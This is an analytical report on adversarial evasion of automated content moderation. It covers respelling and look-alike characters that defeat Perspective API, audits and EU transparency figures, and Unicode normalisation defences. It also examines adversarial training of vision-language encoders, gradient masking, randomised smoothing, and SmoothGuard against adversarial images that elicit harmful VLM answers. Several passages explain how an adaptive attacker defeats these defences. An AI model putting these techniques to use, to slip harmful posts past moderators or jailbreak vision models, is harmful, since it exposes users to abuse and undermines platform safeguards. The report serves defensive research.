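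It is harder still to find out how often the altered spelling is the reason a post gets through. Chai and colleagues call an altered text an adversarial attack only if the detector flagged the original but passes the altered version. A platform normally sees only the altered version, so to apply this definition it would have to reconstruct the original and run the moderator on that too. None of the audits and transparency figures below includes such a comparison, so they can't separate adversarial misses from ordinary ones.

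### Audits of commercial services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) come closest to breaking down moderation misses by cause. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to five commercial text-moderation services, using four labelled datasets, and then sorted 1,086 of the misses by apparent cause. Implicit hate, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name its target, accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses. Spelling variations accounted for 0% to 3%, or about 15 of the 1,086 texts.

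That share is small, but it is weak evidence about deliberate evasion because the texts came from two research datasets, one of them partly machine-written. On a platform, someone whose post is blocked can respell a word and try again, which a fixed dataset doesn't capture. The categories also overlap, since an unusual spelling of a group's name could count as a spelling variation or as a paraphrase of the target (8% to 15% of misses). Some spelling variations are just typos.

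Perspective also appears to miss toxic comments for other reasons. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), an earlier study, compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Identity attacks and political attacks made up 56% of the comments that people found toxic but Perspective scored low.

The services differ greatly even on unaltered text. The table shows the audit's results on Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long comments, half of them toxic.

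| Service | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's cloud service missed almost no harmful comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. On the dataset with the most implicit hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts, even though their characters had not been altered.

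### Perspective from 2017 to 2026

Perspective is the best-documented service of this kind. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 and defined toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

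The first published attack on Google's Perspective API came within weeks of its release. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic phrases from the service's demonstration page and misspelled the insulting words or broke them up with punctuation or spaces. The average toxicity score fell from 85% to 14%. They tried different changes until one worked, so the nine successes show that the attack was possible but don't measure how often it would succeed. Random changes to toxic words were less effective. But a change that worked in one phrase usually worked on the same word in another, so other people could reuse it.

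They also inserted "not" into the original phrases, so that "it's stupid" became "it's not stupid". This reverses the meaning and should have lowered the score sharply, but on average it fell only to 76%. Both results fit a model that responded mainly to the insulting words and missed them when the spelling changed.

Perspective improved after this. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that it made great progress in its first three years in response to criticism. In 2021, Jigsaw introduced a model that reads text byte by byte, the change most relevant to spelling. Lees and colleagues tested it on English comments with up to half of the letters replaced by readable substitutes. At every level of substitution, it was better than the existing Perspective model at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones, but every model they tested got worse as more letters were replaced.

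On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw launched this model for ten new languages and left the existing ones, including English, unchanged. Lees and colleagues planned to move the other languages to it over time. The model handled about 15 requests a second, or 1.3 million a day, a tiny fraction of the whole service's peak. In later tests, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, report "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language, and misspellings still got most of HateBench's posts past Perspective.

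These results are hard to compare over the years because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a full list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A website with a fixed threshold could therefore have started allowing comments it used to block.

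Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use as a baseline for comparison. But after the closure, nobody will be able to test Perspective's robustness by submitting newly altered texts.

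### Error rates published under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, created two public records of moderation. One is a database in which platforms enter a statement of reasons for every moderation action that affects a user. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements that eight large platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Researchers can learn a great deal about removals from the database, but it doesn't cover harmful posts that a moderator lets through, because those posts lead to no action and so no statement.

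The other record is the regular transparency reports, which should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026. The table gives the platforms' self-reported overall figures. The last column shows the share of test items that must have been harmful if each platform calculated all three figures on the same items.

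| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
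| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% | about 59% |

The last column follows from counting errors in two ways. If π is the harmful share, A the accuracy, P the precision and R the recall, then

1 − A = π · [ (1 − R) + R · (1 − P)/P ].

The first term in the brackets covers misses and the second covers false positives. For YouTube's user content, the left side is 0.0108 and the brackets come to 0.9987, so π is 1.08%. A program that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy, 98.92%, so YouTube's accuracy figure doesn't show that its system works well. The recall of 0.15% is so low that YouTube may have counted misses in some unusual way.

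Snapchat's figures can't all come from one set of items, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 90% or more, which is higher than the accuracy it reported. Averaging over countries might explain the mismatch, since Snapchat broke its figures down by country. TikTok's figures imply that nearly all its test items were harmful, possibly because it mainly tested posts that a system or person had already flagged. If so, its recall leaves out harmful posts that nobody had noticed, including any that had been altered and escaped detection as a result.

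Facebook's 52% and TikTok's 93.8% may well measure different things, so they don't show that TikTok catches more. The platforms broke their figures down only by language or country, if at all, and didn't report altered posts separately.

The number of removals is also a poor guide to detection, because it depends on policy too. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, following changes in its policies. The counts are also uncertain. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 0.17 million matching statements in the database.

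### What surrounds the classifier

When a classifier misses a harmful post, other safeguards on the platform may still catch it. Most of these safeguards don't depend on the character codes or exact pixel values that a perturbation changes.

| Safeguard | Altered character in the caption | Small pixel change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a known image | still works | fails |
| Approximate match with a known image | still works | usually works, unless the change targets it |
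| User reports | still work | still work |
| Account signals | still work | still work |
| Human review | works if the post reaches a reviewer | works if the post reaches a reviewer |

**Image matching** compares an upload with fingerprints of pictures that people have already judged harmful. An exact fingerprint changes completely if a single pixel changes. An approximate one summarises the picture's broad pattern, so a change too small to notice should barely affect it. Someone could search for a perturbation that defeats the fingerprint instead of the classifier, but there is no particular reason to expect one made for the classifier to defeat the fingerprint too. Matching can't identify a new harmful picture, and a match on the picture alone can't show whether something like the skunk meme is harmful, because that depends on the words.

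User reports can work against altered posts because a successful perturbation leaves the meaning unchanged for people. But someone has to see the post and object to it, which is unlikely in a group whose members all enjoy the abuse. Facebook reported about 155,000 actions following legal notices from users and organisations, compared with 172 million on its own initiative. These notices concern illegal content, so if Facebook counts ordinary complaints about rule-breaking elsewhere, the comparison understates how much user reports contribute.

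**Account signals** include an account's age, posting rate and previous violations. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose posts repeatedly fail the toxicity check, because an attacker has to try several versions. This would hinder searches like those in HateBench, but it wouldn't stop someone who reuses a spelling that already works.

Human review protects against a perturbation only if the post reaches a reviewer. Hartmann and colleagues describe three common arrangements. A person may decide every case with the score as a guide, a person may review only the posts that score close to the threshold, or the system may act on the threshold alone. Jigsaw advised against relying on the threshold alone. Reviewing only borderline posts may not help much either. In 2017, altering a set of phrases lowered their average score from 85% to 14%, so a site that reviewed everything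 between 40% and 60% would have reviewed none of them.

It is unclear how much human review takes place. In the DSA database, TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, while X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation. Trujillo and colleagues consider X's report implausible, since it made most of its decisions on the same day as the post.

These safeguards could also supply the missing measurement. A platform could take posts that its moderator passed but reviewers later found harmful, restore the standard spelling and run the moderator again. The posts it now flags would be adversarial misses by Chai and colleagues' definition. The count would be too low because it would omit harmful posts that nobody reported. Pixel changes are harder to measure this way because the platform has no original picture to restore.

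### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. Its moderation system misses 20% of ordinary harmful posts and 70% of altered ones. The 70% matches the miss rate for attacked prompts in the Llama Guard 3 Vision test. If nobody alters their posts, the system misses 2,000 harmful posts. If people alter a tenth of the harmful posts, it misses 1,800 ordinary posts and 700 altered ones, for a total of 2,500. It would have missed about 200 of the altered posts anyway, so the alterations cause 500 misses.

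The moderator's recall is now 75%, the same as if it missed 25% of unaltered harmful posts on a platform where nobody alters anything. Instagram's reported 73% could likewise occur with a lot of evasion or none.

The platform might respond with a stricter threshold. If this raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the moderator wrongly flags 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless posts instead of 9,900. Even if the new threshold recovered all 500 of the extra misses, it would flag about 20 more harmless posts for each one. If it caught every harmful post on the platform, it would still flag about four more harmless posts for each additional harmful one. Recovering those 500 posts would also raise the number of flagged posts from 17,400 to 27,800, and at a minute each, reviewing them would take 463 hours instead of 290.

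A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for current services. At the rates the audit measured for Perspective on Civil Comments, the moderator would catch 7,910 harmful posts and wrongly flag 32,670 harmless ones.

### Who bears the errors

A stricter threshold can be worthwhile despite the ratio of 20 to one. A false alarm may take a reviewer one minute and briefly delay the author's post, while a threat that gets through may drive its target off the platform. An altered slur is no less hurtful to the person who reads it. But if the platform removes flagged posts automatically, each false alarm silences someone who broke no rule.

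False alarms also affect some groups more than others. In the audit, the harmless texts that services flagged included replies to hate speech, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and neutral sentences that named a group. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Hartmann and colleagues cite several studies in which Perspective flagged African-American English too often.

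People who write in several languages or scripts face a similar risk. On comments that mixed languages, the version of Perspective in use before the 2021 launch had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, against 0.90 to 0.94 for the larger version of its byte-reading successor. However, the older version didn't support all the languages in the test. In Korean and Japanese, the successor scored harmless test sentences containing a word for "homosexual" at least as high as toxic sentences without it about half the time or more. A rule that treats mixed alphabets as a sign of evasion would add to such errors, for example by flagging a Russian post that gives a film's title in English.

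Wrongful flagging and missed hate often affect the same groups. The audit found that services flagged too many harmless texts about LGBTQIA+ people and also missed a lot of implicit hate against them. Adjusting a single threshold can't correct both errors, because lowering it flags more harmless texts and raising it misses more hate. Protection can also differ between languages without any tampering. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored an insult 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

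## Which defences have held up in tests

In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and is free to search for whatever gets past it. Suppose a forum that bans any mention of parrots converts full-width letters, a wide form common in East Asian typing, to ordinary ones. This defence will look perfect if staff test it only with full-width captions, but an adaptive tester would try a Cyrillic а, which the conversion leaves unchanged. Few defences have been tested adaptively, and even fewer have been tested this way on harmful content.

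### Converting characters back to ordinary letters

Unicode defines two conversions that a platform can run on a caption before moderating it. One of them, compatibility normalisation (NFKC), replaces characters that Unicode classifies as variants with their standard forms. For example, it converts a full-width p or a mathematical bold p to an ordinary p. It doesn't change Cyrillic а, which looks like Latin a, because Unicode classifies it as a separate letter.

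The second conversion is based on how characters look. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of look-alike characters and a procedure for turning a string into its "skeleton". The procedure separates accents from their letters, deletes invisible characters, and replaces each remaining character with the one that represents its look-alike group. Two strings count as look-alikes if they have the same skeleton.

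| Typed word | After NFKC | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| "parrot" in full-width letters | parrot | changes only the letters listed in the table |
| "parrot" in mathematical bold | parrot | parrot |
| "parrot" with a Cyrillic а | unchanged | parrot |
| "parrot" with a zero-width character | unchanged | parrot |
| "párrot" | unchanged | keeps the accent |
| "parrto" | unchanged | unchanged |

The accented row matters because many of the substitutes in the 2019 experiment by Eger and colleagues were accented forms. Deleting every accent would remove these substitutes, but it would also make the French words "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) identical.

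NFKC can also change meaning. It turns "2⁵ parrots" (32 parrots) into "25 parrots". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Consortium's FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFKC for identifiers such as usernames and NFC, a milder form, for general text. A moderation system can tolerate some of this loss, because the platform can display the original caption and give only the moderator the converted copy.

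Skeletons do more damage, especially to languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, becomes the English word "cop". In "попугай", the Russian for parrot, Latin letters replace the о and а, so a tokeniser with a unit for the Russian word can no longer use it. Deleting invisible characters removes the joining controls that Farsi needs. English text is damaged too, since the table maps the digit 1 to a lowercase l and "Flat 11" becomes "Flat ll".

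The Unicode Consortium describes skeletons as an intermediate form for comparing strings, similar to a hash code. An older version of the standard, quoted by mtibben in a programming library's documentation, stated that nobody should use them to normalise identifiers. Comparison suits a list of banned words. The platform computes each banned word's skeleton once and checks whether any word in a caption has the same one. A learned moderator, however, needs text that resembles its training data.

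Running both conversions also requires some care because they disagree on some characters. The look-alike table maps a bold mathematical I to a lowercase l, while NFKC maps it to a capital I, according to the software developer paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Existing software handles the combination in different ways. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo writes that the programming language Rust uses NFC so that mathematicians can keep similar symbols apart, and that a Python library for detecting look-alikes uses no normalisation.

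### Converting only suspicious words

A platform can avoid much of the damage to Russian text by converting lookalike letters only in words that mix alphabets. Unicode's test for this checks whether every character in a string can belong to the same script. The word "parrot" with a Cyrillic а fails the test, so the platform would convert it, while "сор" is entirely Cyrillic and would stay as it is. The platform should test each word separately, because an English caption that contains a Russian film title would fail if tested as a whole.

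Some legitimate words still fail checks for mixed scripts. Under version 17 of the Unicode Consortium's standard, 卡拉OK, the Chinese word for karaoke, counts as a mixture of Chinese characters and Latin letters. It passes under version 18 because that version adds a category for traditional Chinese with Latin.

Someone who knows about a check for mixed scripts can sometimes evade it by writing an entire word in another alphabet. "Scope" can be written convincingly in Cyrillic, but other English words contain letters with no close Cyrillic match. Mathematical letters also pass the check because Unicode assigns them to no particular script, although NFKC normalization converts them to ordinary letters. Any conversion based on a table misses look-alikes that aren't in the table.

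The Unicode Consortium warns that flagging every word with a look-alike in another alphabet would catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words, because so many letters in the two alphabets resemble each other.

The Unicode documents define these conversions but don't measure how many harmful posts a moderation system would catch with them. A useful test would give the system the same altered posts with and without conversion, include genuine multilingual posts to count false alarms, and let the attacker see the conversion table.

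### Training on altered text, or reading it as pixels

The closest measurements come from a competition that Dugan and colleagues organised for detectors of AI-written text. Some teams cleaned the text before classifying it, and others relied on their training data. The table gives the share of AI-written texts that each of four entries detected.

| Team | Approach to altered text | Unaltered | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces |
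|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos | altered texts available for training | 99.3% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| Pangram | normalised all text and trained on varied data | 99.3% | 91.9% | 99.3% |
| CNLP-NITS-PP | detected alterations first, then cleaned the text | 46.7% | 20.8% | 46.7% |
| 1-800-SHARED-TASKS | none | 57.1% | 3.0% | 57.1% |

The detector with no protection failed on nearly every text with look-alike characters. The two strongest entries lost only 2 and 7 points, but Pangram combined normalisation with other methods, so we can't tell from its score how much normalisation helped. The third team's entry lost many points despite its cleaning step. The zero-width results are little evidence for or against cleaning, because the unprotected detector lost no points there either.

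Dugan and colleagues conclude that look-alike characters remain hard to handle without cleaning or normalising the text. Leidos may be an exception, since the description of its entry mentions neither. Its result is consistent with *Perturbations in the Wild*, where a moderation classifier trained on spellings people had actually used performed better.

None of these tests was adaptive. The teams knew all 11 alterations in advance, and every team faced the same altered texts. An attacker would look for an alteration outside those 11, or for the few letters that most affect one detector, as the HateBench attacks looked for the most influential words.

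Boucher and colleagues ran something closer to an adaptive test on models that read text as pixels. Characters that look identical can't affect these models, so the team designed an attack that uses combining marks to change how the text looks, and it caused errors.

The Text Denoising Adapter from *Rainbow Noise* lowered accuracy even on most of the fixed combinations of edits in that study, and its developers did not test it against attacks adapted to the defence.

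### Image encoders trained on perturbed pictures

Adversarial training changes the model's weights, so an attacker who knows the operator has used it gains little and still has to find a perturbation that works. A strong white-box attack is therefore a reasonable adaptive test.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran the most thorough recent test on VLMs in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, with several image encoders and asked it questions about 500 pictures from each of four question sets. The questions in one set, TextVQA, are about words visible in the picture, which a meme moderator also has to read.

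Two of the encoders, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on perturbed images. Both keep their embeddings close to CLIP's so that an operator can put them into an existing VLM. A third, AdvXLCLIP-L, was trained from the start on perturbed images and their captions from a web-scale dataset.

The attackers had access to the whole model. The first attack, Auto-PGD, is a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It ran for 100 steps to move the VLM away from one correct answer. A stronger version tried several correct answers in turn, then repeated the attack with more precise arithmetic on the cases where it had failed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 for both attacks.

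| Encoder | All questions, unaltered | All, first attack | All, stronger attack | Text in pictures, unaltered | Text, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6 | 12.5 | 0 | 42.9 | 0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 4.7 |
| FARE | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 5.7 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 | 39.0 | 16.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the rest of the VLM also trained on perturbed pictures | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 | – | – |

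The best system lost about 5 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures but kept 30.2% accuracy under an attack that reduced the ordinary VLM to zero. The attack still reduced its accuracy by about two-fifths. Its adversarial training had used a budget of only 4/255 and three PGD steps, so some of the protection extended beyond the training conditions.

The text columns are more worrying for memes, because Sim-CLIP and FARE made LLaVA much worse at reading words in unaltered pictures. A moderation system that used them could miss more ordinary memes. AdvXLCLIP-L mostly avoids this, and a larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, scores 42.3%, almost the same as CLIP. But under the stronger attack, AdvXLCLIP-H answers only 17.8% of the text questions correctly.

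The encoder seems to matter most. When Malik and colleagues kept the ordinary CLIP encoder and trained the later parts of LLaVA on perturbed images, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still reduced accuracy under attack to zero. The later layers apparently can't recover information that a fragile encoder has distorted. This is a problem for meme classifiers, because their developers usually freeze CLIP and train only the layers after it.

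Updating a robust encoder during LLaVA's adversarial training also weakened the defence. Under the stronger attack, the captioning score fell from 43.5 to 35.1, on a scale where the unprotected VLM scores about 100 on unaltered pictures. The extra training evidently damaged what the encoder had learned from its much larger original training set.

These are good tests of resistance to pixel changes, but they don't measure judgments about harm. An attack on a question about the colour of a bus succeeds if it produces any wrong answer, whereas an attacker who wants to pass a harmful post needs one particular answer. Malik and colleagues tested attacks of this second kind by trying to make LLaVA write a caption of the attacker's choice. The attacks almost always succeeded with ordinary CLIP, and still mostly succeeded with FARE at 8/255. AdvXLCLIP-L largely resisted them, although the test used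 only 25 pictures with three target captions each.

### How a defence passes one test and fails the next

PGD follows the gradient, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless. The damaging perturbations may all still exist.

For example, the linear moderator described earlier could round each pixel value to one of 16 levels, spaced 17 storage steps apart. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. PGD therefore never moves from its starting point, and the moderator appears perfectly robust in the test.

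An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when calculating the gradient, then moves each value by 8 steps in the direction that lowers the score. If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, about 8 in 17 of them cross to the next level and change by 17 steps. The average change is 8 steps, the same as without the defence, so the score still falls by about 4.72 and the decision still flips.

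Researchers call this effect gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and it explains why many early defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, present it as an advantage. Their encoder, Sim-CLIP+, learns to give a picture and its perturbed copy similar embeddings, and they credit this training with "effectively obfuscating gradients". Some of the robustness may be real, since the method trains on perturbed pictures, but if the encoder mainly hides the gradient, a better search will find perturbations that defeat it.

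The results for the related Sim-CLIP encoder suggest that weak attacks had made it look more robust than it was. In tests by Malik and colleagues, its accuracy was 40% lower under the stronger attack than under the first one, with the same budget. The loss was 45% for FARE, 20% for AdvXLCLIP-L and 11% for AdvXLCLIP-L with the additional training. Either gradient masking or a first attack that was too weak would produce this pattern. Malik and colleagues instead explain the poor results of FARE and Sim-CLIP by their closeness to CLIP's embeddings, which they argue limits how robust an encoder can become. They retrained both encoders for larger images, so the figures apply to their versions.

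Warning a VLM in the prompt that the picture might be altered made it more robust in earlier work, but gave an ordinary VLM only marginal gains when Malik and colleagues tested it with their stronger attack. The warning helped a little more when the VLM already had a robust encoder.

Random noise did better. Malik and colleagues added fresh noise to each picture before passing it to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Accuracy under attack rose from close to zero to about the level of the VLMs with robust encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. The noise seems to disrupt the carefully aligned pixel changes. It raised the similarity between the embeddings of a perturbed picture and its original from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

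Malik and colleagues then tested an attacker who expected noise and averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture to find a perturbation that works on most of them. The noise still helped, but they acknowledge that the defence doesn't withstand a fully adaptive attacker with complete access, and they recommend it only for what they call a black-box setting. That label is misleading, because their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only the details of how the input is processed before it reaches the model. A company that runs a published moderator could face this kind of attacker if it keeps its own processing secret.

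### Adversarial training on hateful memes

Evidence that adversarial training protects a harm classifier is scarce. One example is *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 study that trains CLIP against FGSM and PGD attacks. It uses the Facebook meme dataset that Kiela and colleagues built to test whether CLIP's image or text encoder is weaker. The adversarial training method TRADES seems to have no published test on harmful content.

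The researchers attacked the image, the text or both. They then retrained one encoder on perturbed inputs while freezing the other, and finally retrained both. The table lists all the F1 scores.

| Retrained encoder | Perturbed input | F1, FGSM | F1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| none | image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| none | text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| none | image and text | 62.60 | 61.12 |
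| image | image | 70.10 | 71.65 |
| image | image and text | 62.12 | 71.76 |
| text | text | 68.94 | 72.76 |
| text | image and text | 64.13 | 70.80 |
| both | image and text | 69.89 | 71.39 |

Attacks on text lowered F1 slightly more than attacks on images, but the differences are so small that the two encoders look equally vulnerable. Under PGD, F1 fell by 12.71 points when the text changed and 12.66 when the image changed. Under FGSM, the losses were 11.45 and 11.00. These scores contradict the abstract, which states that the image encoder is consistently weaker and that attacks on text cause smaller declines.

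The study also reports that image attacks moved the embeddings further, but whether a shift crosses the decision boundary depends on its direction as well as its size.

A second claim is that recovery is complete only after retraining both encoders. Under PGD, retraining both raised the score from 61.12 to 71.39, recovering about three-quarters of the loss from the original 75. Retraining only the image encoder gave 71.76 against the same combined attack, so retraining the second encoder as well added nothing. The FGSM results support the claim better, since retraining only the image encoder gave 62.12, no improvement on the unprotected model, while retraining both gave 69.89.

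One of the PGD results is hard to explain. The text encoder stayed frozen while the image encoder was retrained, yet perturbing the text as well as the image no longer lowered the score (71.76, compared with 71.65 for the image alone). Before retraining, a text attack had lowered the score by almost 13 points. The model may have learned to rely more on the image. Alternatively, the researchers may have reused text perturbations made for the original model, which would no longer suit the retrained one. In that case the test wasn't adaptive, and a new search for text perturbations might lower the score again.

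The abstract doesn't settle this. It omits the budget, the number of PGD steps and how PGD changes the text. PGD works only on values that can be adjusted in small steps, so it probably altered the numbers in the text embeddings. Nobody can type such a change into a caption, so the result is weak evidence about look-alike characters.

The table also gives no scores for retrained models on unaltered memes. Every test of a retrained model used at least one perturbed input, so an operator can't tell how many ordinary memes the retraining would cause a model to misjudge.

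The F1 scores may be misleading. Half of the memes in the test set that Kiela and colleagues designed are hateful. If the study used that set and calculated F1 for the hateful class, a program that flagged every meme would score 66.7, more than CLIP scored under any attack before retraining. If the study averaged F1 over both classes, the same program would score 33.3. The version is missing from the abstract, so the drop from 75 to 62 could describe quite different moderators.

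The result is still encouraging because PGD training recovered roughly 10 points on real moderation data. HateProof's repairs were far less successful and lowered the average score on one dataset. But the PGD experiment needs to be repeated with a stated attack budget and new attacks on each retrained model, and it needs to report miss rates and false-positive rates separately.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

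None of these tests rules out a better attack. Randomised smoothing can do so for small perturbations, whatever the attacker knows.

The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and runs the moderator on all of them. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ at every pixel value, and the final label is the one that the moderator gives most often. Let p be the probability of that label on a noisy copy. With two possible labels, no perturbation shorter than

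R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the majority. R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula comes from the worst possible moderator with a given p. Its decision boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the perturbation, at a distance of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. A perturbation of length r brings the picture r/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, which lowers the probability of the original label to

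Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This equals one half when r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other moderator with the same p keeps its majority at least that far.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The problem is that this radius measures the length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels by 8/255 gives a length of

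8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2.

A change of 8 storage steps to all 150,528 values in an image is 38 times the certified radius of 0.32. That radius allows an even change of only about a fifth of a step per value, or a change of 8 steps to 104 of the values. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the attacks on Llama Guard 3 Vision or the other moderators.

A higher p doesn't help much, since the radius is only 0.77 even at p = 0.999. To reach 12.2 with that p, σ would have to be about 3.9, almost four times the full range from black to white, which would destroy the picture. Even σ = 0.25 amounts to 64 storage steps, which could easily make the small print on a meme illegible.

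The operator also has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If the moderator gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, p is above 0.997 with 95% confidence, which certifies a radius of about 0.69. But this takes 1,000 runs of the moderator for one post.

The guarantee is that the label will stay the same, but that label may be wrong. For example, a moderator that labels everything harmless never changes its decision. The guarantee also doesn't apply to captions, because adding a little noise to a character's code would produce a different character.

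### SmoothGuard's measured results

*SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea without a certified radius. It is meant to stop altered pictures from making a chat VLM write harmful answers. The system gives the VLM the original picture and nine copies with added noise (σ = 0.1), then collects the ten answers. A text encoder converts the answers to embeddings, and a clustering program divides them into two groups. The system returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group.

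Su and colleagues tested SmoothGuard by pairing harmful requests with one adversarial picture designed to work on many requests. Llama Guard, a text moderator, then judged the answers. SmoothGuard lowered the average share of harmful answers from 41.4% to 23.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 3.5% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. A chatbot service could also use a moderator to check replies as a defence, since changes to the picture affect judgments of replies less than judgments of prompts.

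The improvement for LLaVA varied widely by category. Harmful answers about fraud fell from 51.3% to 16.9%, while those in the sexual category fell only from 54.1% to 45.9%. Qwen's results are weak evidence for the defence because the attack hardly worked on Qwen even without it. Su and colleagues also don't report how often LLaVA gave harmful answers with an ordinary picture. Some of the harmful answers in the original 41.4% may therefore have had nothing to do with the perturbation, and removing it couldn't prevent those.

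The noise had little effect on ordinary use. Qwen became slightly more accurate at answering questions about objects in pictures, and LLaVA became slightly less accurate. In a smaller test of different noise levels, the attack's success rate fell from 58.8% without noise to 30.9% at σ = 0.1 and 25.8% at σ = 0.3. Higher noise levels brought no consistent improvement.

Su and colleagues made the adversarial picture without accounting for the noise or the vote, so the test wasn't adaptive. An attacker could average over noisy copies, as Malik and colleagues did, and look for a picture that works on most of them. The vote would then help the attacker. If each of ten independent answers has a 30% chance of being harmful, six or more will be harmful less than 5% of the time. If each has a 60% chance, six or more will be harmful 63% of the time.

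Ten answers are also too few for a useful guarantee. Suppose the VLM gave yes/no verdicts and all nine noisy copies received the same one. The 95% confidence lower bound on p would then be only 0.72, and the certified radius would be 0.057. Changing every colour value in a 224 × 224 pixel picture by 8/255 produces a total change more than 200 times that radius.
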